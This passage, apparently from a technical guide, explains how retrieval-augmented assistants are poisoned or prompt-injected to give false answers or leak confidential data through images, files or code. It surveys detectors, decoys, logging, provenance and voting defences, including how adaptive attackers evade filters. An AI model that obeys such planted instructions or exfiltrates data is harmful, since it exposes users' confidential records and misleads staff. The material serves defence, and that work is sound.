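Microsoft's approach is sound but limited. Blocking an exit for data works even when the model is fooled, and Willison observes that vendors have fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by closing the exit. But vendors can block only the exits they have thought of, and even then they can be mistaken, as Microsoft was when it believed the sandbox was closed. Cato's diagnosis is harder to act on because it concerns the model itself. Until someone finds a way to fix the model, vendors will have to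 look for new exits each time they add a feature, and their customers will have to trust them to do so.

### Closing the exits

A company that builds its own assistant can block the route EchoLeak used to send data out by not displaying external images. The software deletes any image or link whose address the model wrote, and builds source links from the retriever's record. Staff can still open the cited wiki page, but the model can't hide confidential data in an address.

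If the company wants to allow some sites, it has to know what each one does. Varonis warns that any approved site that fetches an address supplied by a user could be used to leak data, even if its owner is reputable. The clean-up of the answer also has to finish before the browser shows any part of it, and in SearchLeak it worked correctly but came too late.

The same rule has to apply to files the assistant creates, since other software may follow the links in them. A handler who asks for a PDF of a claim summary rarely needs it to contain live links to outside websites.

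Servers and code sandboxes need a separate limit because they can send data without a browser. Administrators usually block all outbound connections except those the assistant needs, such as a connection to the claims database. The block should be set in the network, where code running in the sandbox can't change it.

A company can test such a block by having the sandbox request a harmless address on the company's own test server. If the request arrives, data can still leave the sandbox, even if the documentation describes it as blocked. The test should cover images, saved files and code, and should run well beyond eight minutes, the time ReLeak's slowest request took. The company should repeat it whenever the assistant gains a new ability.

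Customers of a commercial assistant can do less of this, because the vendor runs the servers. They can ask what the assistant can contact and whether anyone outside the vendor has tested it. They may also be able to switch off features they don't need, such as the code interpreter.

### Narrower searches

The claims manager may have permission to open 40,000 passages, but a question about one claim needs perhaps 60 of them. The assistant's searches can be limited to less than she has access to, for example to the file of the claim she has open. This restriction matters most when the model can run its own searches. SearchLeak's instruction directed Copilot to search the mailbox, and a similar instruction at the insurer could lead the assistant to search all 40,000 passages unless the software restricts it to those 60.

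In the basic design, a planted email can leak only data that is already in the prompt, so narrowing the search affects which data is at risk more than it affects the amount.

The software can also keep outside text away from confidential data. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating the two in the prompt and mention reports that Microsoft's patches included options to keep external communications out of Copilot's context in some situations. They acknowledge that the assistant may then miss relevant information. A personnel department asking about salaries loses little, because emails from strangers seldom help with such questions. A claims manager, however, needs the customer's email and the reserve in the same summary.

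For such questions, the insurer can apply Willison's conditions to each answer separately. If the prompt contains both an outsider's text and a confidential figure, the software removes the ways that answer could leak data by giving the manager only plain text, without images, outside links, saved files or code. This requires every passage to have a reliable label recording its source and confidentiality. The restriction also has to last for the rest of the conversation, because the figure stays in the model's context after the first answer.

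### Approval before sending

If an assistant can send emails, the software can ask the user to approve each one. The user should see the real recipient and the complete text as the mail system will send it, not the model's summary. A reserve in an email to the customer would then be fairly easy to spot.

Approval works only for actions that the software recognises as sending data. Neither EchoLeak nor ReLeak triggered an approval request, since loading an image and saving a file don't normally count as disclosure. People also stop reading requests when they see too many. A manager who approves 50 emails a day may well approve a malicious one too. The insurer could limit requests to emails that go outside the company and draw on a confidential passage.

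### Decoy records that raise an alarm

A decoy is an invented record that no employee has a reason to use. The insurer might create a claim for a customer who doesn't exist, with a reference number that appears nowhere else. If the number turns up in an outgoing request or a file outside the claims system, something has moved data it shouldn't have.

Suppose d of the N records that a victim can open are decoys, and a leak takes r records at random. If r is small compared with N, the chance that it takes at least one decoy is approximately

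$$
P(\text{alarm})\approx 1-\left(1-\frac{d}{N}\right)^{r}
$$

With four decoys among 400 reserves, a leak of five records would include a decoy about 5% of the time. After 50 such leaks, the chance that at least one had included a decoy would be 92%. But attackers don't usually choose records at random. EchoLeak's email told the model to pick out the most sensitive details, so a decoy that looks unusually sensitive should leak more often than the formula predicts.

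The alarm can fail if the attacker disguises the number before it leaves, or if it leaves through a server that the insurer doesn't monitor. To cover these cases, a decoy can contain a login for an empty account. The insurer learns of the theft when someone tries the login, regardless of how the data left.

Decoys also have drawbacks. A handler may retrieve one by accident, so a decoy that appears in an answer should prompt a quick check, while one that appears outside the company should prompt a full investigation. Someone also has to keep decoys out of the statistics and away from any process that pays claims.

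### Logs that link answers to passages

After a leak, the insurer needs to know which data got out. The assistant's citations won't reveal the planted email if it contained an instruction not to cite it. The software should therefore record, outside the model, who asked each question, which passages entered the prompt, what the answer was, and which requests and files followed.

Suppose the customer's email appeared in 12 prompts that also contained 31 different confidential passages. In the basic design, the exposed data is limited to those 31 passages and anything else in the 12 conversations. The insurer needs that list quickly, because the 72-hour period for reporting a breach may already have started. If the assistant can search by itself, the log must include every search. If it can save files, logging must continue after the conversation ends.

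Such a log contains copies of the reserves, so it becomes a target too. The insurer can reduce the risk by storing passage identifiers and versions instead of the full text, provided it keeps the old versions. It should also keep the log out of the assistant's index, or instructions in another planted email could make the assistant retrieve it.

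## Finding a poisoned document

A log can show which passages were used to produce an answer, but someone needs a reason to check it. Known-answer tests, tone monitoring and decoy records can each provide that reason for a particular kind of harm. General detectors try to recognise a poisoned document whatever its purpose. They can examine its text, its position among the other retrieved passages, the model's internal activity as it answers, or how strongly each passage influenced the answer.

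Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean items it flags. Most detectors score each item and flag those above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

### Hidden characters, odd wording and commands

Hidden characters are the simplest thing to look for. Xu and colleagues list a toolkit that hides text when software loads a file, so the index can contain words that no reader sees on the page. The insurer can compare the extracted text with the visible page and list any invisible characters. Persian, Hindi and some emoji need such characters, so finding one doesn't prove an attack.

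The usual measure of odd wording is perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

$$
\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)
$$

where P is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Ordinary prose scores low and a random string scores high. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested a perplexity filter against nine attacks. They set the threshold at the highest score among 1,000 clean texts, so there were almost no false alarms. On Natural Questions, the filter missed every poisoned text from all nine attacks. On HotpotQA, it caught all of Phantom's texts but none from the basic version of PoisonedRAG. With this rule, the oddest clean text sets the threshold, so a few badly scanned letters in the insurer's index could make the filter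 useless.

Scanners for embedded instructions, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, are classifiers that score each passage. The software can block passages that score above a threshold before the model reads them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested released scanners on text that an AI agent's tools return. At their default thresholds, the scanners caught many planted instructions but also flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs. When the researchers set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms, the scanners missed almost every planted instruction.

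At the same false-alarm rate, one of these scanners, PIGuard, caught nearly every attack in BIPIA, a public test set that includes emails and tables. Nobody had checked whether the scanners' training data overlapped with such test sets. A vendor's detection rate on a public test is therefore weak evidence of how many attacks its scanner would catch in the insurer's tickets.

Scanners can also respond to how harmful an instruction sounds and overlook what it does. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) placed a harmlessly worded instruction inside a document, and three scanners gave it scores of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 out of 1. The first had scored the same instruction 0.523 when it stood alone. Scanners may also miss an instruction to leave out a deadline, because it sounds harmless.

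Large general models are better scanners but cost more. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test on web pages, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-alarm rate of the frontier models, about 4–5%. The study also found that in 74% of the cases where a model obeyed a planted instruction, the same model flagged it when asked separately to look for attacks. A separate check before the model answers could therefore stop many attacks that would otherwise succeed.

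### Detection by type of change

A scanner's average score conceals large differences between kinds of poison. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested one detector on four kinds of change to a document. It looks for suspicious phrases and formatting, contradictions within and between documents, and passages whose meaning is unusual for the group. It then combines the resulting probability of poisoning, P, with two other scores:

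$$
T=0.4F+0.35C+0.25(1-P)
$$

F measures how well the documents support the answer, and C how well they agree with each other. The detector flags an answer if T is below 0.5. Because P can lower T by at most 0.25, an answer could pass even when the detector estimated a 90% probability of poisoning. The researchers therefore reduce T further when P exceeds 0.7. In their example, this lowers T from 0.59 to 0.43, so the detector flags the answer.

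The first test used general-knowledge questions, with about 15 poisoned samples per run. The second used 40 rules for writing secure software, 12 of them poisoned:

| Change to the document | Caught, general knowledge | Caught, security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Added a command | 100% | 100% |
| Added a contradicting statement | 53% | 0% |
| Added misleading qualifications | 20% | 0% |
| Swapped a name or number | 0% | 58% |

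Changing 30 days to 60 is an example of the edits in the last row of the table. For these edits, the detector did better on security rules because a changed identifier contradicted other documents, but 17 of its 24 alarms were false.

In a run that mixed all four kinds, the detector caught 40% of the poisoned samples and raised no false alarms on 85 clean ones. With so few clean samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. On another dataset, FEVER, the detector was less accurate than trusting every document.

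### Position among the other passages

Passages that someone wrote to attack a question may form a group of their own among the search results. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, use this idea in the first of three filters between the retriever and the model:

1. The software retrieves 50 passages, converts them to vectors with a second embedding model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
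2. It discards passages whose first 20 tokens largely repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's passages do.
3. If necessary, a language model answers the question from memory and discards passages that strongly contradict its answer. It keeps any passage it can't judge.

The test used 100 questions from each of three collections, with five poisoned passages per question and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model. The first two filters, the recommended default, had these effects:

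| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the filters | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with the filters | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers under attack, without the filters | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack, with the filters | 74% | 58% | 76% |

These figures measure attack success, not detection, but Munir and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the first filter's detection and false-alarm rates in one case. When the poisoned passages no longer copied the question, the filter removed about 17 of 50 passages on Natural Questions, including about half of the five poisoned ones. It must therefore have removed roughly a third of the clean passages too. That may do little damage when 30 others remain, but the insurer's deadline appears on only one wiki page, which the filter could remove.

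The second filter provided most of the protection. By itself, it cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%, while the first left it at 33%. But a company's FAQ pages often begin with the customer's question, so the second filter could discard the pages that answer it best.

The design also needs a long list of search results. With only five passages, grouping was unreliable and attacks succeeded 85–93% of the time. The third filter depends on what the model learned in training. When the researchers asked about ten events that happened after that training, the model abstained every time and the filter discarded nothing. The same would probably happen with a deadline that appears only in the insurer's own contracts.

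### The model's internal activity

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, were among the first to look inside the model for signs of poisoning. They collected examples of correct answers from clean passages and false answers from poisoned ones. For each example, they recorded the activations (the numbers that a model's layers compute) at the last token of the prompt. They trained a small network to place examples of the same kind close together and examples of different kinds far apart. To judge a new answer, the detector finds the most similar of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

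RevPRAG caught 97–99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1–7% of correct ones in tests on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, using five models of up to 13 billion parameters. It did about as well with one poisoned passage as with five. However, it requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial assistant rarely have.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *When Context Bites* and got much weaker results for RevPRAG, with an AUC of 0.71–0.75. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned case higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their test included attacks that had failed to change the answer, while Tan and colleagues counted only successful ones, which may explain part of the difference. Ren and colleagues were also comparing RevPRAG with their own method.

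That method, D-SCAN, measures how the model divides its attention among the passages. If passage k receives a share w of the attention, adjusted for length, the spread is the entropy

$$
H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\log w_k
$$

If five passages have equal shares, H is about 1.61. If one passage has 80% and the others have 5% each, H falls to about 0.78. Poisoned prompts tended to produce such concentration. D-SCAN reached an AUC of 0.83–0.93 with ten answers per question and 0.80–0.88 with one. The poisoned answers also had higher average token probabilities than the clean ones, so a system that sends only uncertain answers to a reviewer would miss many of the poisoned ones.

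All three test sets contained questions that require facts from several documents, which spreads attention across those documents. A question about the insurer's deadline needs only one page. Attention would probably concentrate on that page even if it were correct, so D-SCAN might raise more false alarms on such questions.

### How far each passage drove the answer

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for words that push the model towards an answer in several passages at once. Their detector, TRACE, starts with a fixed opening, "Yes, the answer is:", which the model has not yet written. For each token in a passage, it calculates how much a small change in the token's vector x would affect the probability of that opening, y:

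$$
\text{influence}(x_i)=\left\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\right\rVert_2
$$

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. In the balanced setting, it keeps phrases that appear in at least four of the five passages. It then repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of the fixed opening, and raises an alarm if the same influential words appear in at least three passages.

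The researchers tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG's questions from the same three collections, with five poisoned passages each. Across three of the six models, the balanced setting caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. Another setting reduced false alarms to about 8%. TRACE usually also revealed the false answer the attacker wanted, which gives an investigator a phrase to search for.

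The method looks for agreement between passages, so it can also flag honest documents that agree. In 17 cases where at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. The method can also miss a single planted memo, which doesn't produce agreement across four passages. Chen and colleagues say they have not tested single-document poisoning, which includes most of the attacks an insurer would face from its own contractors.

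### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the insurer scans all 200,000 passages in its index, and five are poisoned. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags about five poisoned passages and 2,000 clean ones. If π is the share of poisoned passages, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$
P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\pi}{d\pi+f(1-\pi)}
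$$

The result depends heavily on π, which is tiny in a company's index. Laboratory tests hide the problem because researchers often make half the samples poisoned. The insurer can improve its odds by scanning only the passages that reach the model. Suppose staff ask 1,000 questions, the assistant retrieves ten passages for each, and one of the 10,000 is poisoned:

| | Whole index | Retrieved passages only |
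|---|---|---|
| Passages scanned | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Poisoned passages | 5 | 1 |
| True alarms | About 5 | About 1 |
| False alarms | About 2,000 | About 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | 0.24% | 0.94% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking those from the full scan takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Checking those from the smaller scan takes about eight hours. If staff ask 1,000 questions a day, the insurer needs a full-time reviewer. Roughly one in every hundred alarms will be genuine, so the reviewer may stop reading them carefully.

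The detectors above would often have false alarm rates above 1%. At 13% per question, TRACE would raise about 130 false alarms for the same 1,000 questions. A scanner that flags a fifth of clean text would raise 2,000. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend their method only for a first screening.

If the software discards flagged passages without review, some questions will lose legitimate passages. At a 1% false-alarm rate and ten passages per question, about one question in ten would lose at least one.

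A second detector helps if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about one true alarm and one false alarm would remain from the 1,000 questions. In practice, two scanners will often flag the same manuals. Combining a scanner with a check of who wrote the passage should work better, because a manual's wording has little to do with its author.

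Reviewers can also save their decisions so that an unchanged passage doesn't raise the same alarm again. They should start with passages written by outsiders or recently edited, and with questions where a wrong answer would be expensive. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 suspicious phrases, because running a model on every page would have cost too much, and then checked every match by hand. An insurer can afford to run a model on 200,000 passages, but checking the matches would still take most of the effort.

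### Plausible text and the limits of anomaly detection

Detectors of this kind will arguably fail against a careful attacker, because they look for passages that differ from genuine ones. An attacker who copies the insurer's page and changes one number produces a passage that hardly differs, and any threshold low enough to catch it will also catch thousands of genuine passages. Giri and colleagues reach this conclusion about their own detector. It failed on swapped facts, and they attribute the failure to its design because adjusting the thresholds didn't fix it.

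The argument holds for detectors that see only the text. Xu and colleagues recommend using other evidence: provenance, behaviour across many questions, and a passage's influence on the answer. An attacker can imitate the data protection officer's style, but the system's record will still show that a contractor uploaded the memo. This check fails if the attacker uses a stolen account or the page owner is dishonest, because the record then looks normal.

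Comparing a passage with an official text or a register of approved rules also works no matter how well the attacker writes, but for many of the insurer's 200,000 passages, no such text or rule exists.

Influence is weaker evidence than the other two, because a correct wiki page affects an answer just as strongly as a false one. An investigator can use influence to find which passage to read, but needs other evidence to judge whether the passage is true.

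Researchers have paid little attention to provenance. Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 works, including 64 on attacks and 56 on defences. In 42 of those on attacks, the attack begins with content placed in the knowledge base. Only four of those on defences concentrate on protecting the knowledge base's content, recording its origin or cleaning it up after an attack.

### Attackers who know the detector

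Few defences have been tested against an adaptive attack, according to Xu and colleagues. Munir and colleagues tested TRIS against one by rewording the question at the start of their poisoned passages. Nearly all the passages still reached the top 50, the second filter stopped almost none of them, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 3% to 32%. Turning on the third filter lowered the rate to 15% but added 16–19 seconds per answer.

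An attacker who could tune passages against the retriever's internal calculations succeeded even more often, 53% of the time against the first two filters. Combining the first and third filters reduced this to 28%. The tests did not include an attacker who also knows which second embedding model the system uses, or the exact thresholds. The 3% in the headline result therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about TRIS, and attackers may learn about it.

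Methods that start from a known wrong answer have held up better.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a feedback button that lets a handler send a suspicious answer and its question to a tracing system called RAGForensics. The system retrieves passages in batches and asks a language model which of them are responsible for the answer, so the investigator doesn't have to search all 200,000 passages.

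This worked well for false facts in the later tests by Zhang and colleagues, but on Natural Questions it missed about 80% of the poisoned texts from three attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. The instructions in those texts also misled the model judging them. A suspect document could mislead an ordinary chatbot in the same way if an investigator pastes it in.

Zhang and colleagues' own system, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a model for its opinion of each passage. It works as follows:

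1. It ranks the passages by similarity to the question and has the model answer from the first five, then the next five, and so on. It stops when half the groups no longer produce the wrong answer.
2. It gives each passage in those groups three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from it, and how probable it makes the wrong answer.
3. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and divides the passages into two clusters. It labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

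The main tests of RAGOrigin covered nine attacks on five collections, with five poisoned texts per question. It missed under 1% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones it examined. Removing the flagged texts reduced the attacks' success rate to at most 1%. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

A 3% false-alarm rate is tolerable because the system examines only a few dozen passages. If one of 20 passages were poisoned, the system would wrongly flag less than one clean passage on average.

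The search has to go beyond the passages the model read. If an attacker planted ten poisoned passages and the investigator deletes only the five in the prompt, the other five move up in the retrieval ranking and the wrong answer returns. When Zhang and colleagues limited the search to the top five retrieved texts, it missed 35–80% of the poisoned texts in six of the nine attacks.

RAGOrigin was also tested against attackers who knew how it works and added honest text, poison for another question, or strings designed to lower two of its scores. On Natural Questions, it still missed almost no poisoned text and wrongly flagged at most 4% of honest text. Attackers can't easily lower the third score, because a passage that no longer resembles the question won't be retrieved.

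RAGOrigin assumes that poisoning caused the wrong answer. Because it always divides the passages into two clusters, it could flag a clean page if the model had hallucinated the deadline. The investigator should rule out hallucination first.

### From the passage to its author

Once the insurer has found the passage, its systems can show which account added or changed it, when, and how. The account holder may not have written the passage. Someone may have stolen the password, or a handler may have copied a customer's false statement into the wiki in good faith.

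The next step is to list everything else the account added or edited in the same period, along with passages elsewhere that repeat the unusual phrase. The contractor behind the 30-day memo, for example, may also have changed the page that tells staff whom to contact about a breach.

### Removing every copy

The insurer should first block the passage from retrieval, which stops the harm without destroying evidence. It should save the file, its edit history and the relevant log entries before anyone deletes the original. Copies can survive in several places:

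| Place | How to find the copies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Source system | Follow the link in the index record | Delete the file or restore the earlier version |
| Index | Search for the document's identifier and for near-identical text | Remove every passage and index the corrected file |
| Cached answers | List the answers that used the passage | Clear them, so that the next person gets a new answer |
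| Assistant memory | Check memories saved during or after those conversations | Delete them and tell the user |
| Files made from answers | Search for the false claim in files by people who received it | Correct the files and index them again |

Memory is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like a document. Xu and colleagues describe three attacks in which poisoned memories influence an agent's later answers or actions, even in other sessions. Files made from answers take the most work to find because employees rephrase what they read. The manager might have written "one month" in the checklist instead of the memo's "30 days", so a search for the exact words would miss it.

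Afterwards, the insurer should ask the original question again from the accounts of people who received the false answer. If the error returns, at least one copy remains.

### Which signals reveal which harm

Nearly all the detection rates above come from tests of attacks that produce a false answer or a refusal. The table's entries for slant, persona shifts and leaks are therefore mostly inferred from how each signal works.

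| Signal | False rule | Slant | Persona shift | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd wording or hidden characters | Rarely: a changed number reads normally | Rarely: the text can be ordinary prose | Sometimes: some attacks need strange strings | Sometimes: the attacker may hide the instruction |
| Embedded command | Only if the passage tells the model to prefer it | Only if it demands a recommendation or refusal | Often, unless the wording sounds harmless | Often, unless the wording sounds harmless |
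| Position among passages | If several planted passages repeat the claim | Weak: one-sided passages may be the largest group | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Internal activity | Promising on small open models | Little evidence | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Influence on the answer | Identifies the passage to check | Identifies the passages that dominated | Shows if the tone changes without the passage | Shows if the disclosure stops without the passage |
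| Provenance | Strong if the wrong person wrote the rule | Strong if one author wrote most of the passages | Useful if an outsider's text preceded the change | Strong if an outsider's text met confidential data |
| Trusted source | Strong where an official version exists | Useful where complete records exist | Limited to a style guide or past answers | No help |
| Check for this harm | Known-answer test | Comparison of viewpoints and missing facts | Tone monitoring | Decoy record |

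## Controls that prevent or limit the harm

Detectors look for poisoned documents that are already in the index. A company can also keep such documents out of the index, prevent searches from returning them for the questions they target, or limit what the model can do after reading them.

### Write access and approval

The cheapest control is to list who can write to each source and remove write access from anyone who doesn't need it. The contractor who uploaded the 30-day memo had access to the shared drive to exchange files, not to set rules. The insurer can leave his access alone and stop indexing the folder. If it indexes folders only when their owners ask, the memo stays out, but so do the useful notes that staff keep in odd places.

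Requiring a second person to approve changes suits documents that set rules. If a company has 800 such wiki pages and staff edit 3% of them each week, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of the 24 edits needs four hours a week. Nobody could review every email and ticket this way. The reviewer should see the changed words separately from the full text, because a change from 30 to 60 is easy to miss in three pages.

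The software also has to index the last approved version of a page, not the current one. Under Microsoft's schedule, edits to indexed files take effect at once, so a review the next morning would come after a day of false answers. Waiting for approval also delays correct changes. An emergency bypass would help when the insurer withdraws a product at noon, but an attacker could use it too, so it should at least alert a second person.

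### Signed provenance

Someone who can edit a file can often change the author's name in it, but a digital signature is much harder to fake. When the data protection officer approves a page, software computes a hash, a short string that changes if any character of the text changes, and signs it with a key that only the officer's account can use. The indexing software checks the signature before it accepts the page. If someone later changes "72 hours" to "30 days", the hash no longer matches and the software rejects the page.

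A valid signature shows whose account approved the text and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the text is true, because the officer may have missed a mistake or someone may have used his stolen account to sign false text. When the software indexes signed pages, it must also record which page each passage came from. It should take the approver's name from that record and never from the passage, which may contain a false one.

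In their survey of 135 works, Xu and colleagues list only two provenance defences that apply before an answer goes wrong. D-RAG decentralises records of origin and access rights, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to tie an answer to the origin of its evidence.

### What researchers attack and what they defend

Xu and colleagues sorted 64 works on attacks and 56 on defences by the first point in the pipeline at which each one acts:

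| Point in the pipeline | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the knowledge base | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| The model's use of retrieved text | 1 | 21 |
| Confidential content | 16 | 19 |

Two of the four defences at the knowledge base are the tracing systems RAGForensics and RAGOrigin.

The contrast between 42 and 4 partly reflects the method of counting. Phantom and ConfusedPilot count as attacks on the knowledge base because they begin there, although a defence inside the model could stop them. Companies can also introduce write permissions and approval as ordinary document management, without a new paper. Experts chose most of the 135 works from 552 eligible ones, so another group might have arrived at different proportions. The researchers still have good reason to want more work on controls at the entry point, because these don't depend on poisoned text looking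 unusual.

In 31 of the 64 surveyed works on attacks, the attacker doesn't need to know the exact questions or records in advance. For example, he might want to make every future answer about a repair firm unfavourable, or to extract as much of an unfamiliar database as possible. Only 2 of the 56 works on defences protect against attacks of this kind, and both concern leaks. None of the surveyed defences against false or slanted answers focuses mainly on unknown future questions.

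A defence tested on 100 fixed questions may miss a document written to target a different question. This strengthens the case for controls at entry, because a document that never enters the index can't affect any answer.

### Separate indexes and limits on sources

The insurer has to index some text that nobody can vouch for, such as tickets, emails and suppliers' brochures. It can keep this text in a separate index from approved policies. When a handler asks how long customers have to report water damage, the software searches only the approved index, so a customer's ticket can't reach the model however well it matches the question.

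As with the register of approved rules, the software has to recognise which questions concern rules. Some questions need both indexes. For example, to say whether a claim is late, the assistant needs the deadline from the wiki and the date of the damage from the ticket. It can search the two indexes separately and take the deadline only from the approved one.

Within an index, the software can limit how many passages one author or outside source contributes to an answer. This helps against attacks like PoisonedRAG that flood the search results, but does little against CorruptRAG, which needed only one passage. An attacker with several accounts can also get around the limit unless the software counts all outsiders as one source.

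### Ranking by trust

A less strict approach is to let every source in but give trusted ones more influence. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested this on lists of 50 documents. The system draws 20 random pairs of documents, with each document 90% as likely to enter a pair as the one ranked just above it. The model answers from each pair, and the system then looks for a consistent majority among the answers.

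Over 50 ranks this makes a large difference. The top document has about a 10% chance in each draw and the last about 0.06%. A poisoned document in first place therefore appears in about four of the 20 pairs on average, while one in last place will usually appear in none. The results with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions follow this pattern. The attack was a planted instruction in one document:

| Position of the poisoned document | Correct answers, no defence | Correct answers, trust-weighted sampling |
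|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| 1st | 30.2% | 60.8% |
| 25th | 55.2% | 67.4% |
| 50th | 49.4% | 68.6% |

Shen and colleagues designed the method for web search, where engineers have spent more than two decades improving how search engines push spam down the list. A company's retriever mostly ranks documents by similarity to the question, so an attacker can raise a poisoned document's rank by wording it to match the question more closely. If the insurer used its retriever's ranking to set the weights, it could give the poisoned document the most weight. The weights should come from the approval record instead.

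### A separate answer from each passage

In the basic design, the model reads all the passages together, so text in one passage can cause it to disregard the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage, or returns "I don't know", and software combines the answers. If one passage contains a claim that the others are outdated, that claim can affect only the answer generated from that passage.

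For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a majority vote. Suppose the leading answer has w votes and the runner-up has s. If an attacker replaces an honest passage with a poisoned one, the leader can lose one vote and the runner-up can gain one, so the lead shrinks by at most two. After r replacements,

$$
\text{lead}\ge (w-r)-(s+r)=(w-s)-2r
$$

The leading answer is certain to win as long as w − s is greater than 2r. With seven votes for 30 days and one for 60, the lead is six:

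| Passages replaced | Worst-case vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 1 | 30 days wins |
| 1 | 6 to 2 | 30 days wins |
| 2 | 5 to 3 | 30 days wins |
| 3 | 4 to 4 | No guarantee |

An added passage does the same damage if it pushes one of the seven out of the top k. If it instead pushes out a passage in which the model found no answer, the lead shrinks by only one.

The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned text says, even if the attacker knows the whole system and the exact question. It requires the model to always give the same answer to the same passage. Detectors offer no such guarantee, because a new kind of text can defeat them.

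Answers to ordinary questions are harder to count, since "30 days" and "a month" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. In the short-answer tests, it kept keywords that appeared in at least 20% of the answers, or in three answers if that was fewer. The model then wrote the final answer from these keywords without seeing any passage. With eight answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two, so "60 days" is removed if only one answer contains it. If two poisoned passages both produce "60 days", it is kept along with "30 days" and the model has to choose between them. Another version has the model read each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. No probability can exceed 1, which limits how much a single passage can affect the total.

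Using RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news would stay correct if an attacker controlled one of ten passages. For questions with short written answers, they could prove this for only 26–38%. Each figure comes from 100 questions and a model with 7 billion parameters. An answer without this proof may still stay correct under attack, and the two kinds of attack they tried on RobustRAG succeeded at most 15% of the time.

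Separation should also help against leaks, although the study did not measure this. When the model reads only the customer's email, the claim's reserve isn't in the prompt, so an instruction in the email can't make the model reveal it.

### When there is only one honest passage

The deadline for reporting water damage appears on only one page of the insurer's wiki. If a customer's ticket gives a different figure, the vote is tied, and if an insider edits the page, the false deadline gets the only vote. The keyword version does no better. With two answers, its threshold is 0.4 answers, so a keyword needs to appear in only one of them, and both "30 days" and "60 days" pass.

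A better way of counting passages wouldn't solve this. Xiang and colleagues point out that useful honest passages have to outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person who had only the passages couldn't tell which to believe. Indexing five copies of the wiki page wouldn't help much either. If the copies update from the same source, one edit changes them all, and even if they don't, a customer can outnumber them by sending six tickets.

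Another method from Shen and colleagues, for shorter lists, comes closer to a solution. The model again answers from each passage separately. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and software finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets tie for largest, the software picks the one with higher-ranked passages. The main model reads the chosen passages together and writes the answer.

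If one wiki page contradicts one ticket, the two sets are the same size, so the ranking decides. The official deadline wins if the ranking reflects approval. But two tickets that agree form a larger set than one wiki page, and they win whatever their rank. For rules, a source's trustworthiness therefore has to override the number of documents that agree, not just break ties. An index that contains only approved rules does this because it excludes the tickets.

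This method also has a mathematical guarantee, but a more conditional one. The attacker must control at most a fifth of the passages and the contradiction checker must rarely err, and the guarantee becomes strong only as the number of passages grows. The checker was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. It also finds no contradiction in a true but one-sided page, such as the eight complaints about firm A.

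### What voting costs

Shen and colleagues compared the two methods with an undefended system, using ten passages and GPT-4o-mini:

| | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, instruction in the top passage | Quality of biographies out of 100, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 |
| Contradiction check | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 |

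RobustRAG's performance drops most on biographies because a list of frequent keywords is a poor basis for writing several paragraphs. With the smaller model Mistral 7B, it also lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 56.2% to 46.4%. Xiang and colleagues had reported much smaller losses on short answers, but they used fewer questions and simpler scoring. Three researchers worked on both systems, so the later figures don't come solely from a competing team.

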